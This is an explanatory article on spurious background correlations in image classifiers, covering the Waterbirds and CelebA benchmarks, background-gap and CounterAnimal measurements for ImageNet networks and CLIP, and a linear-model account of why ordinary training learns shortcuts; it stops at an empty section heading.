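# Spurious background correlations in classifiers and group-robust training methods

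## What is a spurious background correlation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled photographs, which tend to show things in their usual surroundings, such as cows on grass or camels in deserts. A spurious background correlation is a link of this kind between label and background. The background helps the classifier predict the label in the training data, but it doesn't determine whether an animal is a cow. A classifier that relies on the background does well on typical pictures but fails on atypical ones, such as a cow on a beach. Group-robust training methods are designed to make classifiers accurate on atypical pictures as well.

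*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to study the problem under controlled conditions. Waterbirds has since become a standard test. Each picture shows one bird, and the task is to classify it as a waterbird or a landbird. The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning a property of the picture that determines the label. The background is a spurious feature (or spurious attribute), meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

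### The construction of Waterbirds

The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with a species name and a pixel-level outline for each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes and others) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

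In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on each background. Researchers use the validation set to tune and choose between models, and the test set to measure the final result. Sagawa and colleagues could balance these two sets only because they made the pictures themselves. Someone who collects natural photographs can't produce more of the rare combinations on demand.

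A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a later method, lists their sizes in all three sets:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
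| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The correlation holds in the two majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but not in the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Some papers print these counts with the two classes swapped. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) all list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The 95% rule holds in both versions, so it doesn't reveal the error, but Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land. The test set also suggests that landbirds are the larger class, since they make up 4,510 of its 5,794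 birds.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Consider a rule that labels an image "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land, regardless of the bird. It correctly classifies all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, which together make up 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). It misclassifies all 240 images in the two minority groups.

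Ordinary training gives a developer little protection against such a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula has no separate variable for the background. A mistake on a waterbird counts the same whether the bird is in a forest or at sea, but pictures of waterbirds at sea are about nineteen times as common.

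To make the failure visible, one has to measure accuracy group by group. Write $a$ for the spurious attribute and $g = (y, a)$ for a group, and let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of examples in group $g$ that the classifier labels correctly. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g \,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

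*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest error rate of any group, which is one minus the worst-group accuracy. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, whatever the weights. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average accuracy the classifier could get if the four groups were mixed in any other proportions. This bound does not cover other changes, such as a new species, a new camera, or a background that is neither forest nor water.

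A trained network does better than the background-only rule, but not as well as its average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, 2.3 points above the background-only rule, and its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, 60 points above the rule. The network has clearly learned something about birds, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how much. Training accuracy doesn't help either, because it was 100% in every group.

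Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because it weights each group $g$ by its share of the data, $p_g$. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, with the same correlation, the rare groups are just as rare there, and failing on them lowers the average only slightly.

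*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the general problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. On test pictures with the same layout, all three rules give the same answers, so a high score doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically.

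The balanced test set of Waterbirds is data of the second sort. On it, the background-only rule is right for 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half. Sagawa and colleagues calculate their "average accuracy" for Waterbirds by weighting the accuracy on each test group by that group's share of the skewed training set. Readers of results tables can mistake this figure for the plain share of test images classified correctly. It instead estimates how the classifier would do on new images with the training set's correlation, and the background-only rule again scores 95.0% on it.

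### CelebA

The second standard image dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with little background, and annotations of their traits. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender, which the annotations record as male or female, as the spurious attribute. The correlation between the two was already present in the photographs, so they did not have to create it by pasting images together.

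Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 show men who are not blond, 22,880 show blond women, and 1,387 show blond men. Idrissi and colleagues calculate from these counts that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier with ERM and measured an average test accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

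Waterbirds and CelebA usually appear side by side, but their correlations have different structures. In Waterbirds, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy from the background alone. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, because most of the women aren't blond either. Answering "not blond" for everybody is right 85% of the time, and no rule based on gender alone does better. Gender is therefore a poor substitute for hair colour here, but it can still change a prediction. When a classifier has some evidence of blond hair, seeing a man's face counts heavily against the answer "blond", and 98% of the men are in fact not blond.

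Accuracy is also harder to measure on CelebA. Its validation and test sets have the same skew as the training set, and the test set contains only 180 blond men. Each of them accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy, so a difference of a point or two between methods may be noise. The same paper by Sagawa and colleagues adds a third dataset, made of sentences, in which words such as "never" are correlated with one of the labels.

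### When is context legitimate evidence?

Waterbirds live near water, so a birdwatcher who sees a blurred shape on a lake is right to think of ducks first. The claim that a classifier should not use the background in the same way therefore needs an argument.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when chance or a third variable produces it, rather than causation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, starts from that idea but defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This can't be literally true of the training set. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training pictures with a water background show a waterbird, against 23% of the training pictures overall, so the background is very good evidence of the label there. In the test set, waterbirds make up 22% of the pictures on both water and land, so the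 background no longer helps predict the label. The definition therefore makes sense only relative to some other set of pictures, which someone has to choose.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The rest used looser criteria, often more than one at a time. In 126 papers a correlation counted as spurious because it would not carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because using it could do harm, and in 53 because a human would not use it.

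None of these criteria can be determined from the data alone. On relevance, Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a man with a fish he has caught. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "tench" but not "angler". Waterbirds likewise depends on a stipulation that the background has no bearing on the kind of bird. No correlation holds under every conceivable change in the data, so requiring a correlation to carry over to new data means nothing until someone specifies which changes matter. A correlation that fails the statisticians' test can still be useful. Tide height and moonlight both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

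For backgrounds, the most workable criterion is probably whether the proportions of the groups will stay the same. If waterbirds in forests will be more common in use than in the training set, or if mistakes on those birds are especially serious, the background is a liability. If the proportions are stable, a classifier that ignores the background discards useful information. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) gives the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality image, which is hard to identify on its own and much easier on a desk. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) found that removing the natural context lowered current models' accuracy by some 12 to 16 points.

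Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. Their experiments show that removing the background can lower or raise accuracy. They used a detector to find the object in each picture and gave the classifier only a tight crop around it. On a dataset of fungi, whose species grow in particular habitats, a network trained and tested on crops reached 45.0% accuracy, against 47.6% with whole pictures. Part of that loss may be due to bad crops, since the detector was less precise on fungi. Cropping also lowered the ImageNet accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained on images paired with text, from 82.1% to 77.2%. But on Spawrious, a synthetic dataset in which each dog breed has its own kind of background in training and a different one in the test, cropping raised accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%.

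Stable proportions do not always make a correlation safe to rely on. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the corner of the scan, and because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could predict the disease fairly well this way. It performed much worse on scans from new hospitals. If the model had been used only in the original hospitals, and their pneumonia rates had not changed, the token would have remained statistically good evidence. But the token has nothing to do with the lungs, and no physician would diagnose from it. A patient with pneumonia in a hospital where the disease is rare would be the most likely to go untreated.

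## How strongly do image classifiers rely on backgrounds?

The 60% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reflects a correlation that Sagawa and colleagues set at 95%. In ordinary photographs, nobody knows the strength of the correlation in advance, and the background varies along with other things, such as the light, the distance and the animal's pose. Researchers have therefore either looked for photographs that differ in little but the background or changed the background artificially. Both approaches have weaknesses, and their estimates differ a good deal.

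### History: camera traps (2018)

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Its background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 such images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animals such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network could classify some images correctly by learning which animals appear against which backgrounds.

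Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites and tested it on pictures from those sites and nine others. At the ten training sites, they used pictures from even days for training and odd days for testing, which kept the season and vegetation the same. The network misclassified 19.06% of the test images from the training sites and 41.04% of those from the new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the higher error rate at the new sites.

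The background may not explain the whole gap in error between familiar and new sites. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap roughly halved, from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error at new sites was still more than twice as high. Cropping removes most of the background, but some remains inside the box, and the animal becomes larger in the network's input. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle still differ between sites. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers depend on the places in their training data, but it can't separate the effect of the background from that of the site's other features.

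### History: ImageNet-9 and the background gap (2020)

To isolate the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. They grouped some of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Each image comes with a box around the object, and an algorithm called GrabCut finds the object's pixels.

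With these tools, Xiao and colleagues made several versions of each picture. In some they removed the object by blacking out the whole box around it, filling the box with copies of the surrounding background, or blacking out only the object's pixels. Blacking out only the pixels leaves a silhouette, so it doesn't test the background alone, but filling the box leaves hardly any trace of the object's shape. Networks trained on any of these versions classified about 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

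That result concerns what a network can learn when it has nothing but the background. To find out what an ordinary network does when the object is there as well, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a new background. In one test set, Mixed-Same, the background came from another picture of the same class (a dog on some other dog's lawn). In the other, Mixed-Rand, it came from a picture of a random class. The background gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

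$$\text{background gap} = \text{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \text{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

The background gap compares accuracy on Mixed-Rand with accuracy on Mixed-Same, rather than on the original photographs, because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy and both pasted versions contain the same sort of artefacts. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the originals correctly, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images. Its background gap is therefore 6.0 points, whereas a comparison with the originals would have put its reliance on backgrounds at about 20 points.

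The gap was 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the ImageNet pictures of the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's larger number of images or its finer classes explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, although the ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five ImageNet networks and only the third-highest accuracy. The more accurate networks still used the background. Among the networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate correctly classified 41.5% of the background-only pictures, and the most accurate 45.7%. Better networks seem to extract more from both the object and the background, and to give the object more weight when the two disagree.

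For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, and trying more backgrounds can only raise it. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect. In a more typical test, a network classified about 35% of pictures correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background, though this figure includes errors caused by damage from pasting.

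Training on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label, made classifiers rely less on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand test images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues later reduced reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9 by retraining only a network's last layer.

### History: CLIP and CounterAnimal (2022–2024)

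Meanwhile many developers moved from classifiers trained on one labelled dataset to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. It consists of an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same kind, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a caption $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and takes the class whose caption is most similar:

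$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, without training on the skewed training set of a benchmark like Waterbirds. It could still have learned the same correlation from web images, where waterbirds are also mostly on water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, it was correct on 99.1% of those on land and 90.5% of those on water.

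CLIP nevertheless had a reputation for robustness, because it did well on altered versions of ImageNet on which ordinary classifiers did poorly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. They built a test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, removed the unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. Then they ran one CLIP model on all the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background into a "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45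 classes of animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones.

That drop of 30 points overstates the problem, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups using this same model's results, so some of the drop will be due to chance. Other CLIP models give a fairer test, and their drops range from 9.4 to 21.0 points, excluding models that share the first one's architecture or training data. Among models trained on the LAION-2B dataset, the drop shrank with size, from 20.0 points for a small model to 10.6 for the largest. Filtering the training data more carefully also helped, but adding more data didn't reliably help.

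ImageNet classifiers often had smaller drops than comparable CLIP models. With one common architecture, the drop was 10.0 points after ImageNet training and 14.4 to 20.9 after CLIP training. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these particular correlations. The selection of images also affects this comparison, because images that one CLIP model misclassifies will tend to be misclassified by related CLIP models.

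Wang and colleagues tested whether captions reduce reliance on backgrounds, since a sentence that mentions both the bear and the snow gives a model some reason to tell them apart. They continued CLIP's training on pictures of objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class usually had its own colour. The captions named either the object alone or the object and the colour. When the colours changed in the test, neither kind of caption gave a meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training.

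### How much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from the background? (2025)

CounterAnimal compares different photographs rather than the same animal on two backgrounds, so the gap between its easy and hard groups includes the effect of anything else that tends to change with the background. For instance, the flamingos are on water in the easy group and against the sky in the hard group, so many of the hard photographs presumably show them in flight. Two papers from 2025 tried to find out how much this matters.

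Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, reasoned that if the background caused the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups, removing the background should close it. They used a segmentation model to outline every object in a picture. For each outline, they painted everything outside it grey and cropped the picture to the outlined area. They then kept the crop for which CLIP gave the true class the highest probability. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower in the hard group than in the easy group on the original photographs, and still 8.5 points lower on the crops.

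Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label to choose the crop, which no classifier in use could do, but they meant this only as a diagnosis. Using the label hardly affects the result. When they chose the crop using the confidence of several CLIP models instead, the remaining gap was 8.8 points. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the object's outline as an extra input, and the gap only fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

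Rubinstein and colleagues raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.7% by applying the same grey-background treatment with the birds' true outlines, so the background accounts for most of the failures on these pasted pictures. On CounterAnimal, it accounts for perhaps 6 or 7 points of the 15-point gap, and for some models the gap barely changed. Even 6 or 7 points may be an overestimate, because cropping also makes the animals more similar in size.

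In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) located the parts of a picture that supported each of CLIP's wrong answers. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small patches. Their method groups similar patches, blocks one group at a time, and measures how much the similarity between picture and caption falls. This produces a map of the regions that support the answer, which they compared with outlines of the object and the background. They counted an error as background-driven if its map mostly covered the background.

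The CLIP model in the study misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. By this measure, the background explains less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In 60.4% of the errors, the evidence for the model's prediction was on the animal itself, which the model had confused with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

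This estimate is probably too low. The background can determine whether a classifier predicts "jaguar" or "cheetah" even when most of the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the animal's coat, and the method would attribute such an error to similar classes. The method also counts only errors. If water helps CLIP recognise a water ouzel (an example from Agarwal and colleagues), the background raises accuracy in the easy group without causing errors there, which can account for part of the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues' figure deserves more weight because they removed the background.

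A second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also points to a larger effect. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though a few classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. Some of the drop may be due to the editing, since the edited images were compared with the original photographs and not with a control like Mixed-Same. The share of background-driven errors rose to 15.6%, and shrinking the object in the frame roughly doubled it again, an effect that won't show up in benchmarks with large, centred animals.

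Wang and colleagues' comparison between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers is also in doubt. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well a model distinguishes pictures of a class from misleading pictures, which instead show something that often appears with the class. CLIP did this better than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did it better than smaller ones. The choice of test pictures may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, whereas the misleading pictures in *From What to How* included 50 artefacts that researchers already knew from an existing dataset.

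### Where things stand in 2026

The newest measurement replaces the choice between matching and random backgrounds with a graded scale. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They ranked each pairing by the distance between the new object's class and the class that the scene had originally shown. An ImageNet classifier has one weight vector $u_i$ in its final layer for each class $i$, and the distance is

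$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged, after rescaling, over ten classifiers. Two kinds of songbird are close together on this scale, and a songbird and a television are far apart.

In all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, accuracy declined as the distance between object and background grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. CLIP followed the same trend. As with the background gap, both sets of images compared are pasted pictures, but these models had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of nine, so the larger figures don't mean that reliance on backgrounds has grown since 2020. When shown only the empty scenes, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, accuracy was higher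 for more distant objects, and nobody knows why.

Some of these errors happen even though the network has detected the object. Vision transformers process an image in patches and usually combine them into one summary, which determines the answer. Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many patches pointed to the correct class but the summary did not. In the model they studied most closely, the correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of such cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the first answer with the second raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though they measured this on the same images they had used to choose the rule.

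In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested whether larger models solve the problem. They evaluated 194 public vision-language models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, in zero-shot classification, measuring accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows an urban or country car pasted onto an urban or country background, next to a second urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations form eight groups, and accuracy is often lowest for a group in which the car matches neither the background nor the second object.

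The table gives their rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Accuracy measured | Correlation with model size | Correlation with training data size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| UrbanCars, nothing conflicts with the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UrbanCars, background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
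| UrbanCars, second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| UrbanCars, both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues emphasise the fall in correlation from 0.68 to 0.05 and conclude that size stops helping when a picture contains several misleading cues. The lower rows are more informative about backgrounds. Larger models are still clearly more accurate when the background conflicts with the car, and the correlation is almost as strong as when nothing conflicts. It weakens mainly because of the second object. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that larger CLIP models had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, where only the background was supposed to vary.

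Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the effect of size is better described as unpredictable than harmful. In one family trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict worst-group accuracy either. Two models with 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

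The case Sarridis and colleagues make for training data needs some caution. Their correlation with data size includes models trained on as few as 13 million images, which averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and would probably have scored poorly on any benchmark. They also attribute a difference of 25 points between two datasets of about two billion images, 78.7% against 54.1%, to filtering alone. But the models behind those averages also differ in architecture, and models trained on DFN-2B, another filtered dataset of that size, averaged 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

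Large multimodal models join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. An early test by Wang and colleagues found the CounterAnimal pattern in them. With twenty names to choose from, LLaVA-1.5 identified 40.1% of the easy animals and 30.1% of the hard ones. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) also found that these models rely too much on spurious visual cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from questions about real pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used human checks and artificially altered pictures to identify the errors that came from spurious correlations. Its benchmark covers 124 types of spurious correlation, only some of which involve backgrounds.

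These models can also show background reliance by reporting an object that isn't in the picture because the scene suggests it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to check for this directly by asking the model whether an object is in the picture, erasing the object, and asking again. A second "yes" can't come from the object. The paper also trains three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5) to stop inferring objects from scenes while still answering correctly about objects that are present. After this training, the models reported fewer absent objects, and their overall performance held up or improved in most tests. This suggests that scenes had caused some of the errors, although a model that had only become less likely to say "yes" would also report fewer absent objects.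 Counts of these errors can't be converted into a background gap, so they don't show whether these models depend on backgrounds more or less than CLIP does.

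## Why does ordinary training learn the background?

Ordinary training learns the background for three reasons. Using a background that usually matches the label lowers the average loss. The background is also often easier to learn than the shape of an animal. Finally, a large network can memorise the few pictures that break the pattern, after which relying on the background causes almost no training error. These causes act together in photographs, so most of what researchers know about each one comes from small artificial problems.

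### The correlation lowers the average loss

In Waterbirds, a land background is nineteen times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds (95% against 5%). Suppose a bird is blurred, and its shape and the overall class frequencies together make "waterbird" ten times as likely as "landbird". If the background is land, the odds of waterbird to landbird become 10 to 19, so the classifier with the lowest average error predicts "landbird". It will be wrong about most blurred waterbirds on land, but right about a larger number of blurred landbirds there.

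This cause requires only that the core feature, the object's shape, sometimes leaves the label uncertain. It can arise even with a small network and a sound training method. If the shape always determined the label, the background would add no information, but ordinary training could still learn a shortcut, as a simple linear model shows.

### A linear model with core, spurious and noise features

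Sagawa and colleagues introduced the model in their 2020 paper, and Idrissi and colleagues used a version that is easy to follow in numbers. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and three kinds of features:

$$x = (4\,x_{\text{spu}},\; 1\,x_{\text{core}},\; 20\,x_{\text{noise}})$$

The core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ varies around the label with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its correlation with the label is 1, and a classifier that used it alone would make about one mistake in $10^{11}$ examples. The spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ varies in the same way around an attribute that agrees with the label in 90% of cases, a correlation of 0.8. The 1,200 noise features vary around zero and are unrelated to the label. The scales 4, 1 and 20 determine how fast the classifier learns each kind of feature.

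The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and all weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of label times feature, which is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. Each weight is then multiplied by its feature again in the sum, so the spurious feature contributes $3.2 \times 4 = 12.8$ for every 1 from the core feature. The spurious feature is less reliable, and it contributes more after this first step only because its values are larger.

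After some steps, the majority examples are on the correct side by a wide margin and add almost nothing to the gradient. Nearly all of it then comes from the minority examples, for which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. Moving weight to the core feature would correct them, but so would using the noise features. An example's 1,200 noise values form a vector with a squared length of about 10,800, nearly perpendicular to the noise vector of any other example. A gradient step on one minority example therefore changes its own output about 10,800 times as much through the noise as through the core feature. Even if 100 minority examples push the core weight in the same direction, the noise corrects each of them about a hundred times faster. Once they are corrected, the loss is close to zero on every example, and little gradient is left to increase the core weight.

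When Idrissi and colleagues plotted the trained classifier's predictions, the spurious feature divided the plane in two, with small regions of the opposite prediction around the minority training examples. A new minority example has different noise, so it falls outside these regions and the classifier gets it wrong.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested how much of this depends on memorisation by training a similar linear classifier with and without noise features. In both cases it learned the spurious feature first. Without noise features, it later moved to the core feature, which was the only way to correct the examples that the spurious feature misclassified. With noise features, it could memorise those examples and kept relying on the spurious feature. Bayat and colleagues also proved that, for very large training sets and almost no regularisation,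 the classifier without noise features gives nearly every new example its true label, while the one with them gives it the label that the spurious attribute suggests. In this model, then, learning the spurious feature first is not enough to make the classifier keep relying on it. But the core feature here is clean enough to fit every training example. When it is not, the background can improve the classifier's predictions on the training set whether or not it can memorise examples.

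### Why a few exceptions cost less to memorise

A classifier with more than enough parameters to fit every training example is overparameterised. Many settings of its weights fit the data perfectly, so the training method determines which one it ends up with. For logistic regression on such data, gradient descent approaches, up to scale, the solution with the smallest norm:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

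Sagawa and colleagues compared what two kinds of solution cost in these terms. In their version of the model, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Memorising an example requires some weight along its noise vector, and because these vectors are nearly perpendicular, each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared norm. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise every example whose core feature happens to mislead, and these make up a constant share of all $n$ examples. With constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ for the size of the noise, they proved

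$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The first bound holds for at least one solution that ignores the core feature, and the second holds for every solution that ignores the spurious feature. If the minority group is small enough, a solution that relies on the spurious feature has a smaller norm than any that ignores it.

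Their full theorem also covers solutions that mix the two features. They prove that a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whereas a model without noise features can get below one quarter if training gives the minority more weight. The proof requires a majority of at least 99.95%, far more than the 95% in Waterbirds, so the evidence for realistic data comes from experiments.

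In Idrissi and colleagues' example, the core feature is accurate but needs a larger weight for another reason, its small scale. Changing the output by 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature and ¼ on the spurious feature, a 16-fold difference in squared norm.

### Are larger models worse for minority groups?

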